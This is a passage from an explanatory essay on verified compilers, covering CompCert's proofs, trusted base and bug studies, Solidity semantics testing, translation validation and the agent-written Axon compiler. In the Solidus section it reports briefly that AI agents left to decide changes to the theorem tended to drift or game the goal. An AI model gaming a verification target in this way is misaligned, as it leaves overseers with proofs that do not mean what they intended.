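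That is fine here, but a proof that always allowed the target program to wait would be worthless for endless runs. The source program could take infinitely many silent steps, each matched by no step, while the target program was stuck. Leroy calls this the infinite stuttering problem. The solution is to attach a measure, for instance a whole number, to every source state and to require that it go down whenever the target program waits. For branch tunnelling, the measure is the number of do-nothing instructions still to be skipped. It is 2 at point 4, 1 at point 5 and 0 at point 6. Since a whole number can't go down forever, the target program must eventually move. (An instruction that only jumps to itself has no final destination. The pass stops looking for one after a fixed number of jumps and leaves the loop in place, so the target program loops too.)

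Choosing the relation takes most of the thought in such a proof. With the right relation, one only has to check the diagram for each kind of instruction, and RTL has just eight.

### Register allocation in full

Consider a C function that takes a number n and returns (n + 1) × n. In RTL it might look like this:

```
1:  a = n + 1
2:  b = a * n
3:  return b
```

RTL allows any number of variables, but a processor has a small, fixed number of registers. Variables that don't fit in them go on the stack, which is much slower. The register allocation pass decides where each variable goes, and it can put two variables in the same register if the program never needs both values at once.

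To find out when that is, the pass calculates which variables are live at each point, meaning that the program may still read their current values. It works backwards from the end. The variables live before an instruction are those live after it, without the variable that the instruction sets, plus the variables that it reads:

```
instruction       live before     live after
1:  a = n + 1     n               a, n
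2:  b = a * n     a, n            b
3:  return b      b               (none)
```

In a loop, the sets depend on one another circularly, so the compiler recalculates them until they stop changing. Leroy proves only that the final sets contain everything they need to, not that they are as small as possible. An unnecessary variable in a set may waste a register, but it can't make the compiled program wrong.

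Next, the pass builds the interference graph, which has an edge between any two variables that must not share a register. For each instruction, the pass joins the variable being set to every other variable that is live afterwards. Instruction 1 sets a while n is live, so an edge joins a and n. Instruction 2 sets b, and no other variable is live afterwards, so b has no edges.

Choosing registers is now a matter of colouring the graph, with registers as the colours, so that the two ends of every edge get different colours. Doing this with few colours is a notoriously hard problem in general, and compilers rely on heuristics. CompCert used one by George and Appel, in ordinary Caml code with no proof. For this function it could put n and b in register R3 and a in R4:

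```
1:  R4 = R3 + 1
2:  R3 = R4 * R3
3:  return R3
```

A small checker, written in Coq and proved correct, then examines the proposed colouring. It checks that the two ends of each edge have different registers and that integer and floating-point variables are in registers of the matching type. Suppose a bug in the heuristic had put all three variables in R3. With n = 6, the first instruction would overwrite the 6 with 7, and the second would compute 7 × 7 = 49 instead of 7 × 6 = 42. The checker would reject this colouring because the edge between a and n would have R3 at both ends. Compilation would then stop with an error, which the definition of a verified compiler allows.

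For the proof, the obvious relation between source and target states is that every variable has the same value as its register. A run with n = 6 shows that this is too much to ask:

```
before instruction    source program            target program
1                     n = 6                     R3 = 6
2                     n = 6, a = 7              R3 = 6,  R4 = 7
3                     n = 6, a = 7, b = 42      R3 = 42, R4 = 7
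```

In the last row n is still 6, but its register contains 42. The compiled function is nevertheless correct, because nothing will read n again. Insisting on the obvious relation would practically rule out sharing registers. Leroy's relation therefore covers only live variables:

```
value of v  =  value of reg(v)     for every variable v live at this point
```

Here reg(v) is the register or stack slot assigned to v. The relation also requires both programs to be at the same point in the code with the same memory. The relation holds in all three rows. Only n matters in the first, a and n in the second, and b in the third. Leroy remarks that this condition captures the essence of register allocation, and that he had never seen it stated explicitly in the compiler literature.

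The remaining task is to prove the diagram. Suppose an arithmetic instruction sets a variable v from variables x and y, the states before it are related, and v is live afterwards. Since the instruction reads x and y, both are live before it, so reg(x) and reg(y) hold the same values as x and y. Both programs therefore compute the same result, and v matches reg(v) after the step.

Any other variable w that is live after the instruction was also live before it, by the rule for liveness, so w matched reg(w). The source program doesn't change w, and the target program writes only to reg(v). The graph has an edge between v and w, and the checker has confirmed that their registers differ, so the write doesn't change reg(w). So w still matches, and the new states are related. If v is not live after the instruction, the instruction is useless and the pass replaces it with one that does nothing, which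 leaves every live variable as it was.

This argument uses every part of the pass. Leroy found that the textbook rules for liveness and interference are the minimum that the proof needs. The argument does not depend on the number 6 or on this particular function, so together with similar arguments for the other kinds of instruction, it covers every program that the pass will process.

The current allocator gives the unproved code more freedom. *Validating Register Allocation and Spilling* (Rideau and Leroy, 2010) describes a proved checker that compares the code before and after allocation instead of checking the colouring. It works backwards through the function and infers which variables must equal which registers. In the example, the return requires b = R3. Before instruction 2 this becomes a = R4 and n = R3, and before instruction 1 only n = R3 remains. As Gallium's *Register allocation*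 explains, unproved code can then perform the entire translation from RTL to LTL, and developers can change the algorithm without a new proof. The allocator introduced in CompCert 2.0 in 2013 also relies on checking the result after allocation.

### What the proof cost

The whole development came to 42,000 lines of Coq and took about three person-years. The compiler's algorithms made up 14% of the lines, the semantics of the languages 10%, and the correctness proof 76%, so each line of algorithm needed, on average, more than five lines of proof. A typical pass took between 1,500 and 3,000 lines.

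The semantics was the smallest part of CompCert. Clight's definition took 1,100 lines, and each intermediate language's took between 300 and 600. The developers wrote these definitions once, and they apply to every program the compiler is given. An engineer who writes a new engine controller in C doesn't have to define what its code means or prove anything about its compilation. The semantics already assigns behaviours to it, as it does to every other program in the language.

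Other projects use the same definitions, and Blazy, who worked on CompCert from early on, gives examples in an interview with Kamburjan (2024), *On Mechanized Semantics for Verified Compilation*. The VST project used the Clight semantics to build a logic for proving C programs correct, and CompCert's theorem extends the results to the compiled code. Two compilers for synchronous languages, Vélus and L2C, produce Clight, which CompCert then compiles.

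Leroy compared the speed of code compiled by CompCert and by GCC 4.0.1 on a PowerPC. Standard benchmarks used features of C that CompCert didn't support, so he assembled 17 small programs, including a ray tracer, a text compressor and cryptographic routines. On average, CompCert's code was 7% slower than GCC's at GCC's first optimisation level and 12% slower at its second, but more than twice as fast as GCC's unoptimised code. Leroy considered the test suite too small for definite conclusions, but sufficient to conclude that CompCert's code was fast enough for critical embedded systems. CompCert took at most about twice as long as GCC to compile the programs.

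### CompCert today

CompCert now accepts almost all of the 1999 and 2011 versions of C. The developers added most of what Clight had lacked, including goto in 2009, 64-bit integers in 2013 and functions with a variable number of arguments in 2014. The proof now starts from CompCert C instead of Clight. CompCert C is a larger language, and its expressions can have side effects. The first proved pass now sets the order in which f() and g() are called.

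CompCert's target language has five versions, for PowerPC, 32-bit ARM, 64-bit ARM, x86 and RISC-V. According to CompCert's manual, the compiler has 15 passes, while the commented source code from CompCert (2025) lists 20, including minor ones such as removing unused labels. By 2018 the proof had grown to 100,000 lines and six person-years of work, according to Kästner, Barrho and colleagues (2018), in *CompCert*.

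CompCert's code still runs about 10% slower than GCC 11's at the first optimisation level on a 64-bit ARM processor. The gap is wider for programs that spend their time on large matrices, because CompCert doesn't optimise loops. Blazy describes loop optimisations as particularly hard to prove correct.

A 10% loss matters less in critical systems because many of their developers are afraid to optimise at all. Kästner and colleagues describe a case from MTU, a company that builds diesel engines for the emergency generators of nuclear power plants. Its engineers had compiled the engine's control software with a conventional compiler and all optimisation switched off, partly to avoid bugs that the optimiser might introduce. When they switched to CompCert and turned optimisation on, the worst-case processor load fell by about 28% and the program needed about 40% less stack memory. The conventional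 compiler might well have outperformed CompCert with its own optimisation on, but CompCert's proof made optimising acceptable to the engineers.

The theorem applies only to safe source programs, so MTU's engineers also used Astrée, a separate tool that can prove that a C program has no undefined behaviour. They changed very little of the source code because their coding rules already restricted it to a simple subset of C. The software was certified under IEC 60880, a standard for nuclear power plants.

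CompCert's adoption took longer in aviation. In 2012, Bedin França, Blazy and colleagues, several of them from Airbus, evaluated it for flight control software at level A, the most critical level, in *Formally verified optimizing compilation in ACG-based flight control software*. In March 2026, CompCert's developers announced its qualification for a new onboard computer in the ATR 42 and ATR 72, two regional passenger aircraft. This was the first time a manufacturer could claim certification credit for critical avionics software because of the compiler it used. Aerospace Innovations' *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* explains that formal verification of the source code can now replace some tests of the compiled code.

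### CakeML

The other main verified compiler is CakeML, which compiles a large part of Standard ML, a functional language. Its developers use the proof assistant HOL4, and their proof extends further than CompCert's at both ends. It includes the type inferencer, which works out types the programmer hasn't stated, and it continues past assembly language to machine code for six kinds of processor. ML programs need a garbage collector, which reclaims memory while the program runs. *Verified CakeML compiler backend* (2019) describes a verified garbage collector and a verified library for arithmetic on integers of any size. Other researchers have used CakeML to build verified compilers for more languages, such as PureCake for a language similar to Haskell.

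CakeML's compiler has also compiled itself inside the proof assistant. The developers have a tool that turns a HOL4 function into a CakeML program and proves that the two behave alike. The compiler is a HOL4 function, so they applied the tool to it and then ran the compiler on the resulting program. This produced machine code and a theorem that the code implements the compiler. CompCert has no such theorem about its own executable, which an unverified Caml compiler builds.

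## What the proof takes for granted

CompCert's proof starts from a data structure that represents a C program and ends at one that represents assembly code. Programmers write text files, however, and processors run binary instructions, so other software has to cover the distance at both ends. The trusted base of a proof is everything that must be right for its guarantee to hold and that the proof itself does not cover. In 2009 Leroy listed four parts of CompCert's:

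- the formal semantics of the source and target languages
- the parts of the compiler that had no proof, which were then the parser, the assembler (which turns assembly text into binary instructions) and the linker
- the tools that turn the Coq development into a compiler one can run
- Coq itself

Thirteen years later, Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, searched the whole list for places where an error could lead to wrong code. They also studied two variants of the compiler, including CompCert-KVX, which targets another processor.

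### Coq and the tools around it

Leroy worried least about Coq. Whenever someone proves a theorem, Coq constructs a complete proof, and a small part of the software, the kernel, checks it. Bugs elsewhere in Coq therefore shouldn't let a false theorem through. Even so, developers have found about one critical bug a year in Coq. One let users prove a falsehood with any data type that had more than 255 variants. Monniaux and Boulmé still think such a bug is unlikely to undermine CompCert's proof by accident. CompCert's developers would have to trigger it without noticing, and it would have to let through an optimisation that goes wrong too rarely for tests to catch.

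The Ethereum Foundation describes a subtler risk in Lean. A component called the elaborator translates what people write into the kernel's language. A bug in the elaborator couldn't make a falsehood provable, but the kernel might check a valid proof of a different statement from the one the author intended.

The translator that turns CompCert's Coq code into Caml has no proof either. CompCert may be the only major project that relies on it, so the translator has had little testing elsewhere. Monniaux and Boulmé know of no bug in it that makes CompCert miscompile anything. They also examined where proved code calls unproved Caml code, such as the register allocator. In Coq, a function always gives the same result for the same argument, but a Caml function can return the number of times it has been called. One could then prove in Coq that two calls give equal results when they never do. The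 register allocator keeps some data between calls, but this seems unlikely to cause wrong code.

Researchers have worked a good deal on this part of the trusted base. In *Œuf*, for example, Mullen, Pernsteiner and colleagues present a verified compiler for a subset of Coq's programming language, so programs in that subset no longer need the translation to Caml. Monniaux and Boulmé found bugs elsewhere, and therefore suspect that such work interests experts in proof assistants more than it makes compilers more reliable.

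### Where CompCert's bugs were

All the bugs in Monniaux and Boulmé's study were outside the verified parts of CompCert. Two were in the unproved code that prepares a C program for the first verified pass. One involved a program with two arrays called t, a global one of three bytes and a local one of four. Immediately after the local t, on the same line, the program declared another array with the same length as t. Under the C standard, the new array should have four bytes, but CompCert gave it three.

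Most of the bugs were at the other end, in the code that expands some assembly instructions into several and then prints the result as text. Malformed output does little harm because the assembler rejects it. But CompCert printed the operands in the wrong order for certain instructions that multiply and add in one step, and CompCert-KVX printed "nand" as "and". On four kinds of processor, a faulty test for whether two operands were in the same register could produce wrong code for copying a block of memory. These ordinary programming mistakes lasted because programs rarely use the instructions concerned and nobody had tested every case.

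An error in a semantics can be worse, because proofs will rely on it. CompCert's assembly semantics lists the registers that each expanded instruction overwrites. For three kinds of processor, some of these lists wrongly omitted the register that holds the return address, the place where execution continues after a function finishes. No compiled program went wrong, because on those processors CompCert always saved the return address at the start of a function. Many compilers skip this step in functions that call no others. If CompCert's developers had added that optimisation, they could have proved it correct even though some compiled functions would have returned to the wrong place.

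Another questionable assumption is that a program's requests for more memory always succeed. On a real machine they can fail, and careful programmers check for this. Under that assumption, an optimiser could in principle delete the check and still be proved correct. Monniaux and Boulmé know of no CompCert pass that does this.

### Csmith and the verified passes

Yang and colleagues independently tested CompCert with Csmith, the random program generator they used to find more than 325 compiler bugs. They reported bugs to the developers of eleven C compilers, ten of them unverified, so the study also gives some idea of how much difference a proof makes.

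Csmith's programs must avoid the 191 kinds of undefined behaviour in the 1999 C standard, and their results can't depend on 52 further choices that the standard leaves to the compiler. Csmith analyses each program while generating it and adds checks where necessary, for example to keep an array index within bounds. The program prints a checksum of its global variables. If three or more compilers disagree on the checksum, the minority is probably wrong, so nobody needs to know the right checksum in advance. A bug common to most of the compilers could make the majority wrong, but Yang and colleagues never saw even two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output.

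LLVM had 202 of the bugs and GCC had 79, largely because the team concentrated on these two compilers, whose developers responded to reports. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs the highest priority. Csmith found many bugs in the middle end, the part of a compiler that transforms and optimises intermediate code.

It found bugs in CompCert too. Apart from its name, this function was one that CompCert 1.6 silently miscompiled:

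```
int at_least(unsigned x) {
    return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

The expression 1 && x is either 0 or 1, and −1 is less than both, so the function should always return 1. CompCert's code returned 0, as would an unsigned comparison, which treats −1 as the largest possible number. This bug and five similar ones were in unproved code that ran before the first verified pass. Partly in response, Leroy extended the proof to cover C's implicit conversions between integer types.

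Two more bugs came from a gap in the PowerPC semantics. CompCert generated an instruction with the offset −44,432 in a 16-bit field, which can't hold a number below −32,768. The semantics omitted this limit because the developers had assumed that the assembler would reject out-of-range numbers, which it did here.

Csmith found no bugs in CompCert's middle end, although every other compiler in the study had bugs there. Yang and colleagues tested CompCert for about six years of processor time, and by early 2011 its development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could no longer find errors that produced wrong code. This is strong evidence that the proof works, but only for programs that Csmith could generate, which had no floating-point numbers, strings, recursion or dynamically allocated memory. For instance, Csmith could not have found the multiply-and-add bug, because that instruction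 works on floating-point numbers and CompCert uses it only when a program names it explicitly.

### What the text of a program means

A parser turns the text of a program into a tree that shows which parts belong together. For 2 + 3 * 4, the tree has the addition at the top, with 2 on one side and the product of 3 and 4 on the other. The semantics of the toy language, and of C in CompCert, is defined on such trees. If a faulty parser read 2 + 3 * 4 as the tree for (2 + 3) * 4, the verified compiler would produce code that leaves 20 on the stack instead of 14. The correctness theorem would still be true, because 20 is the value of the tree that the compiler received.

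It is hard to say what it would take to fix this by proving that the parser preserves meaning too. Leroy asks what meaning a program's text could have other than that of the tree that parsing produces. If the text gets its meaning from the parser, every parser is correct, including the one that changes the result from 14 to 20.

Jourdan, Pottier and Leroy (2012), in *Validating LR(1) Parsers*, used a grammar as the missing standard. A grammar is a set of rules for building phrases out of smaller phrases. This one covers sums and products:

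```
expr    →  expr + term    |  term
term    →  term * factor  |  factor
factor  →  number         |  ( expr )
```

The vertical bar means "or". In 2 + 3 * 4, the left side of the multiplication has to be a term, and 2 + 3 isn't one, because a term can contain a plus sign only inside brackets. The rules therefore allow only one reading, 2 + (3 * 4). Each rule also comes with an instruction for building the corresponding piece of tree. The grammar thus determines which trees belong to which texts without mentioning any parser, and correctness becomes something one can prove. Leaving out some technicalities, the two main theorems are:

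```
soundness:      parse(w) = v             ⇒  G derives w with tree v
completeness:   G derives w with tree v  ⇒  parse(w) = v
```

Here w is a text, v is a tree and G is the grammar. Completeness also rules out ambiguity. If G derived the same text with two trees, parse would have to return both, but a function returns only one result.

To prove these theorems, Jourdan and colleagues used an existing tool, Menhir, to generate the parser's tables from the grammar. They then wrote a checker, which they proved correct, to compare the tables with the grammar. The C grammar had 263 rules, and the check took 19 seconds. The check runs once, when the developers build CompCert, so they would find a bug in Menhir before any user had the compiler. The new parser ran about five times slower than the old one, which made compilation about 20% slower.

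The method needs a formal grammar, and the one in the C standard isn't enough by itself. Consider this line:

```
a * b;
```

In C, the line `a * b;` declares b as a pointer if a is the name of a type, and multiplies a by b if a is a variable. The grammar allows both readings, and the right one depends on declarations that may be hundreds of lines earlier. Jourdan and colleagues put a second parser in front of the verified one to label every name as a type or a variable. This pre-parser has not been proved correct. If it mislabels a name, the verified parser will follow the grammar correctly but produce a parse of a different program from the one in the source file.

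The standard settles such questions in English, which can be ambiguous too. If two "if" statements come before a single "else", the grammar lets the "else" belong to either. The standard's rule assigns it to the nearest preceding "if" that the syntax allows. Jourdan and Pottier (2017), in *A Simple, Possibly Correct LR Parser for C11*, constructed a program for which this rule has two readings. If only the text up to the "else" counts, the "else" belongs to the inner "if", and a later line is invalid. If the whole program counts, the syntax rules out the inner "if", the "else" belongs to the outer one, and the program is valid. Every compiler they know of follows the first reading, although the rule's wording allows both.

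Jourdan and Pottier's parser handles all these cases, and CompCert uses a slightly extended version of it. They don't claim to have proved the parser correct, because they have no specification to prove it against. The parser itself is the shortest and simplest specification of C11's syntax that they know of. Leroy's question is therefore still open for this part of the language.

### Checking a semantics against the language

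The same difficulty affects the semantics, which Leroy considered the most delicate item on the list. A proof can't show that a formal semantics matches the C standard or the way programmers use C, because neither is a mathematical object. Leroy suggested three other ways to gain confidence in the semantics.

Experts can check the semantics by reading it, since it is short compared with the compiler, but they can miss errors. CompCert-KVX targets the KVX processor, which has an instruction that reads memory and, according to its manual, returns 0 if the address is invalid. The developers wrote this into the semantics, and the proofs went through. But the processor treats whole pages of memory as valid or invalid, while CompCert's semantics treats any address outside a variable or array as invalid. For an address just past the end of an array, the semantics therefore gave 0, although a real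 processor might return any number. The developers later changed the 0 to an undefined value.

Another option is to run the semantics on test programs. CompCert comes with an interpreter that executes C programs step by step according to CompCert's C semantics. Running it shows a mismatch with C that Monniaux and Boulmé describe. A C program may store a small number in a few bits of a larger memory word. If nothing had been stored in the rest of the word, CompCert's semantics in 2022 treated the whole word as undefined, and the interpreter stopped with an error when the program read the number back. The program is valid C, but it wasn't safe under this semantics, so the correctness theorem guaranteed nothing about it.

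The third approach is to compare the semantics with one developed independently by other people, who are unlikely to have made the same mistakes. Leroy had in mind proofs that two semantics agree, but informal comparisons also help. Frama-C, a tool for analysing C programs, and Csmith are each based on somebody's reading of the C standard. Frama-C's *Explaining why Csmith matters even more than previously anticipated* (2011) recounts how Frama-C's developers debugged it with programs that Csmith generated. They found that some of these programs had undefined behaviour, even though they compiled and ran without trouble, so Csmith had bugs too.

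Without such a comparison, two sound proofs may not combine into a single sound proof. The developers of seL4, an operating system kernel, proved their C code correct in another proof assistant, Isabelle. Monniaux and Boulmé write that Gernot Heiser, seL4's lead designer, prefers to compile with GCC and check the resulting machine code, partly because nobody can be certain that CompCert and the Isabelle proofs make the same assumptions about C.

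Monniaux and Boulmé would give priority to the target language by checking CompCert's assembly semantics against real processors. A formal description of ARM's instructions has passed tests from ARM's validation suite, but CompCert can't simply adopt it because CompCert's semantics is more abstract. For instance, a pointer in CompCert is a block and an offset, while on the processor it is just a number.

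### Solidus and the meaning of Solidity

Solidity has much less to check a semantics against than C, which has a detailed standard and many independent compilers. Solidity is the most popular language for smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain and often control money. Its usual compiler, solc, can translate a contract into an intermediate language called Yul, and then into instructions for the Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM). In July 2026 the investment firm Paradigm announced Solidus, a project to build a verified Solidity compiler in Lean.

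The part from Yul to the EVM already has a proof. According to Paradigm's *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research*, each compiled program gives the same outputs as its Yul source for all inputs, apart from details such as gas, which measures the computation a program uses. AI agents wrote all the code and proofs in about ten weeks, for roughly $150,000 at list prices, and no human read a line of the code. Axon, a verified compiler that Claude Code wrote in Lean, follows the same idea. According to Rinard (2026), in *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler in Lean*, its proofs remove any need to examine the verified code.

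The theorem's exact statement kept changing as the agents worked, and Paradigm's team had to decide which changes were acceptable, because agents that made these decisions themselves tended to drift or game the goal. The team is now running a contest to make the compiled code cheaper to run. Paradigm's *Beat a Formally Verified Compiler* tells entrants that any rewrite is "correct by construction" if the theorem still holds, but the original announcement warns that entrants will probably be able to exploit subtle gaps in the verification.

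Paradigm could start from existing semantics for Yul and the EVM. *How We Formalized Ethereum Execution* (2026) describes how Nethermind's developers followed the Yellow Paper, Ethereum's official definition, and tested their work against an official test suite. Paradigm found nothing comparable for Solidity itself. It states in its announcement that no formal semantics exists, but it overlooks *A deep embedding of Solidity in Isabelle/HOL* (Marmsoler and Brucker, 2025). Paradigm also points out that Solidity has no official formal specification other than solc, so in practice solc's output determines what a contract does.

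Paradigm therefore wrote its own semantics, solidity-lean, and invited the public to find mistakes in it. Paradigm's *About the Spec Hunt Challenge* explains the procedure. An entrant submits a contract and a call to one of its functions. The organisers' software compiles the contract with solc, runs it on the EVM, and separately runs it according to solidity-lean. It then compares the returned data, errors, recorded events and stored values from the two runs. If they differ at all, an AI agent looks for the cause and corrects the semantics. Several contracts that expose the same mistake count as one.

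One of the accepted submissions came from danrobinson (2026), in *d204 push-after-dangling-write deep-clears (WS2 residue)*. These are its main lines, with comments added:

```
arr.push();              add an element to an empty array
arr.push();              add a second one
S storage p = arr[1];    let p refer to the second element
arr.pop();               remove the second element
p.a = 5;                 write 5 to where it used to be
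arr.push();              add a second element again
return arr[1].a;         read it
```

With solc, the result is 5. solc adds an element only by increasing the array's recorded length, on the assumption that the unused space contains zeros, so the 5 is still there. Solidity-lean cleared the new element first and returned 0. This mistake became visible only after an earlier correction, because the write through p previously had no effect. The agent reviewed the submission and corrected the semantics in about an hour.

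If someone had completed Solidus with the earlier version of solidity-lean, the theorem would have required the compiled contract to return 0. The proof would have been valid, and Lean would have accepted it, but the same contract returns 5 when compiled with solc.

The contest calls this a soundness gap, meaning that the semantics gives a wrong answer. It also counts coverage gaps, where the semantics rejects a contract that solc accepts. Another submission by danrobinson revealed that solidity-lean had a coverage gap because it looked up the types inside a library's data structure as if the current contract had declared them. Coverage gaps are less dangerous, just as it is safer for a compiler to report an error than to miscompile.

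According to the leaderboard on Paradigm's *Break the Formal Semantics*, the ten leading entrants had found 252 distinct mistakes by late October 2026, 61 of them by the top entrant. The total is a poor guide to how many remain, and the contest excluded some parts of Solidity, such as embedded assembly code. Correcting a mistake can also break existing proofs. rappie_eth's *Dynamic-array copy from a fixed mapping-bearing struct element panics* (2026) ended up with the status "needs review", which covers findings that the agent couldn't classify with confidence and those whose correction broke a proof it couldn't repair.

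The contest can only bring solidity-lean closer to solc. The Csmith study compared several compilers, so a bug in one could be identified when its output differed from the majority's. The contest compares solidity-lean only with solc, and its rules treat every disagreement as a mistake in the semantics. If an entrant exposes a bug in solc, the agent will presumably copy it into solidity-lean, and a compiler proved correct against solidity-lean will have to reproduce it. Deciding that solc is wrong would require another standard for what Solidity programs mean.

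Even so, a practical reason to put this much effort into a semantics is that all Solidity contracts share it, so a mistake found through one contract needs correcting only once.

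## Why a translator need not be deterministic or trusted

A language model picks its tokens at random, according to their probabilities, so the same request can produce a different program each time. Many programmers think this is enough to show that language models are not like compilers. In December 2025, the security company Trail of Bits argued in *Can chatbots craft correct code?* that programming stayed deterministic as it moved from assembly to C to Python, but that programming with language models is not deterministic. Even with the randomness set to zero, an update to the model can change its answer. The essay also describes the difference as one of "semantic guarantees", which are a separate matter from determinism.

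### Determinism, predictability and correctness

A translator is deterministic if the same source program always gives the same target program. It is predictable if a small change to the source makes only a small change to the target. It is correct if every target program it produces preserves the semantics of the source program. Determinism is neither necessary nor sufficient for correctness, though people often confuse these three properties.

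Axon, the compiler that Claude Code wrote in Lean, was deterministic, but for part of its development it had a bug in how it calculated remainders. It uses two instructions. The first divides, and the second multiplies the quotient by the divisor and subtracts the result from the dividend. For 17 and 5, the quotient is 3 and the remainder is 17 − 3 × 5 = 2. Rinard recounts that the compiler put the quotient in a register that still held the dividend or the divisor, overwriting a number the second instruction needed. If it overwrote the 17, the second instruction computed 3 − 3 × 5 = −12. Because Axon was deterministic, compiling the program again would have produced the same wrong code.

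For a translator that is random and always right, take the stack machine compiler and let it toss a coin at every sum and product:

```
                heads                            tails
compile(a + b)  compile(a), compile(b), add      compile(b), compile(a), add
compile(a * b)  compile(a), compile(b), mul      compile(b), compile(a), mul
```

The expression (2 + 3) * 4 now has four possible translations, and all of them leave 20 on the stack. The old proof needs only one new fact, that the order of the top two numbers doesn't affect their sum or product. The correctness theorem then holds whichever translation the compiler picks. Semantic preservation is a relation between two programs, S and T, so it doesn't depend on how the compiler arrived at T or whether it would produce the same T again.

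Ordinary compilers aren't especially predictable either. A programmer who adds one variable to a C function may push another out of its register and onto the stack, which can change the assembly code throughout the function. Hardly anyone minds, because the function's behaviour changes only as the semantics of C prescribes. (That can still be a large change. Replacing < with <= in a loop may make the program read past the end of an array.)

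Trail of Bits gives an example of a faulty translation in which randomness plays no part. It asked three leading models of the time to translate a C function that returns n + 1 into Python, and all three wrote a Python function that returns n + 1. Trail of Bits objects that this changes the meaning. With 32-bit integers, n + 1 doesn't fit if n is 2,147,483,647, and the C standard leaves the behaviour undefined. Python's integers have no upper limit, so the Python function returns 2,147,483,648.

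Whether this counts as a mistranslation depends on which semantics of C is used. Under the C standard, the function has undefined behavior on that input, so refinement guarantees nothing there and the translation is correct. CompCert's semantics defines the result as −2,147,483,648, so under it the translation is incorrect. Neither verdict depends on whether the models give the same answer every time.

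Eline (2026) gives a different reply in *Some Thoughts on the LLMs-as-compilers Analogy*, pointing out that very few people use a verified compiler. Programmers rely on GCC, Clang and the standard Java and Rust compilers even though all of them have bugs. Eline argues that the real difference is what happens after someone reports a bug. A compiler's developers can find the faulty code, repair it and add a test to keep the bug from coming back, but nobody can yet find and correct the parameters behind a language model's mistake.

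Determinism helps with this, because a bug that appears in one run out of a hundred is hard to track down. But Eline's point matters most to people who have to take a translator's output on trust because they have no way to check it.

### Translation validation

A validator is a program that takes a source program and a target program and returns true or false. Leroy calls a validator verified if it comes with a formal proof that:

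```
∀S, T   (Validate(S, T) = true  ⇒  S ≈ T)
```

Here S ≈ T again stands for the chosen preservation property, such as refinement. Given a verified validator, a few lines turn any compiler Comp, however unreliable, into a verified compiler Comp′:

```
Comp′(S)  =  OK(T)    if Comp(S) = OK(T) and Validate(S, T) = true
             Error    otherwise
```

The proof is just as short. If Comp′ produces T, then Validate(S, T) = true, and so S ≈ T. The proof assumes nothing about Comp, so Comp could be buggy, random, or a language model. CompCert's current register allocator works this way. Leroy recommends the method whenever the validator is smaller and simpler than the compiler, because the validator is then easier to prove correct.

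In *CryptOpt*, Kuepper, Erbsen and colleagues applied validation to a translator that works at random. CryptOpt produces assembly code for the arithmetic on very large numbers that cryptography needs. It starts with correct code and makes a random change, either using different instructions for an operation or moving an operation elsewhere. It times the result on the actual processor and keeps the change unless the code is slower. It repeats this process many times. A validator proved correct in Coq compares the final code with the source program, so nobody has to trust the search. On average across ten types of processor, the code ran 1.74 times as fast as GCC's.

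The validator runs both programs symbolically, with formulas in the registers instead of numbers. It keeps the formulas in an e-graph, a data structure that groups expressions known to be equal. For example, the validator sorts the terms of every sum, so (x + y) + z and x + (z + y) become the same entry. If the two programs' results are the same entry, the validator accepts the code.

A validator like this can only use the rules its developers gave it. Without the rule that y + y equals 2 × y, it would reject a correct target program that differed from the source program only in replacing one expression with the other. Adding rules helps, but no validator can accept every correct pair and reject every incorrect one. Suppose one could. Let S be a program that loops forever without any output, and let P be any program that produces no output and can't go wrong. P preserves the semantics of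 S exactly when P never stops. The perfect validator would therefore determine whether each such P ever stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this in general. Since a verified validator must never accept an incorrect pair, it has to answer false whenever it can't establish S ≈ T, so it will sometimes reject correct code.

Many validators used in practice have not been proved correct. According to course notes from the University of Washington, translation validation dates back to a 1998 paper by Pnueli and colleagues, and Alive2 is the tool that applies it to LLVM today. Alive2 compares a function before and after an optimisation and regularly finds bugs in LLVM. But Kuepper and colleagues note that it has a much larger trusted base than a proved validator, because it depends on a complete general-purpose solver for logical formulas.

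A bug in a validator can cause a false alarm, which rejects a correct optimisation, or a missed alarm, which lets an incorrect one through. Regehr and Livinskii, in *Looking for Missed Alarm Bugs in a Formal Verification Tool*, explain that false alarms are fairly easy to find, because an engineer can investigate every error that Alive2 reports. To find missed alarms, they needed pairs of similar functions that behave differently, and LLVM miscompiles code too rarely to supply them. So they generated random functions, changed each one slightly, ran both versions, and kept only the pairs that gave different results. Alive2 should report an error for every such pair.

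If a validator rejects a translation, a random translator can try again and produce a different one, whereas a deterministic compiler will produce the same code. If a model translates a program correctly only one time in ten, fifty independent attempts have a more than 99% chance of including a correct translation. A verified validator can pick it out, provided that it can recognise the translation as correct. But retrying also makes missed alarms more dangerous, because each attempt is another chance for a flawed validator to accept a wrong program.

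### Proof-carrying code and certificates

A validator has to establish that the target program T is correct without being given a proof. Proof-carrying code shifts this work to the producer of the program. A certifying compiler outputs T with a proof that T satisfies some formal specification, T ⊨ Spec. The recipient runs a checker on the proof and needs to trust only the checker. Checking the proof is mechanical, even if finding it took much ingenuity.

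Proof-carrying code gives a different guarantee from translation validation. A validator compares the compiled program T with the source program S, so T satisfies every specification that S does. Proof-carrying code checks T against a specification without needing a source program. Leroy's example of such a specification is type and memory safety. A calculator program that gets every sum wrong can meet that specification, as long as it never accesses memory that doesn't belong to it.

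A compiler can also supply evidence that S ≈ T. Rinard proposed this in 1999 under the name credible compilation. Each time the compiler transforms a program, it outputs a certificate that relates the new program to the old one, and a checker examines the certificate. This is still translation validation, but the certificate helps the validator with the difficult part. Axon uses credible compilation for its optimisations.

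### Axon and CertiCoq

Rinard supervised Claude Code as it wrote Axon from scratch in 34 days. About four fifths of the project's 38,188 lines of Lean are theorems and their proofs. Axon's source language resembles early Fortran, with numbers, one-dimensional arrays, loops and conditions, but no user-defined functions. Claude also wrote the semantics, about 200 lines for the source language and 500 for the ARM instructions that the compiler uses.

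Every program goes through two passes, one that breaks it down into simple instructions and one that turns these into assembly code. Both passes have ordinary correctness proofs, but the optimisations between them don't. Instead, each optimisation outputs a certificate with facts such as "x equals 5 at this point" or "a in the new program equals b in the old one". A proved checker tests whether the facts hold and are enough for semantic preservation. If the check fails, Axon discards the optimisation and continues with the program as it was before. A bug in an optimisation can therefore make the compiled program slower but not incorrect. Axon is also proved to compile every well-formed program, which Leroy's definition of a verified compiler doesn't require.

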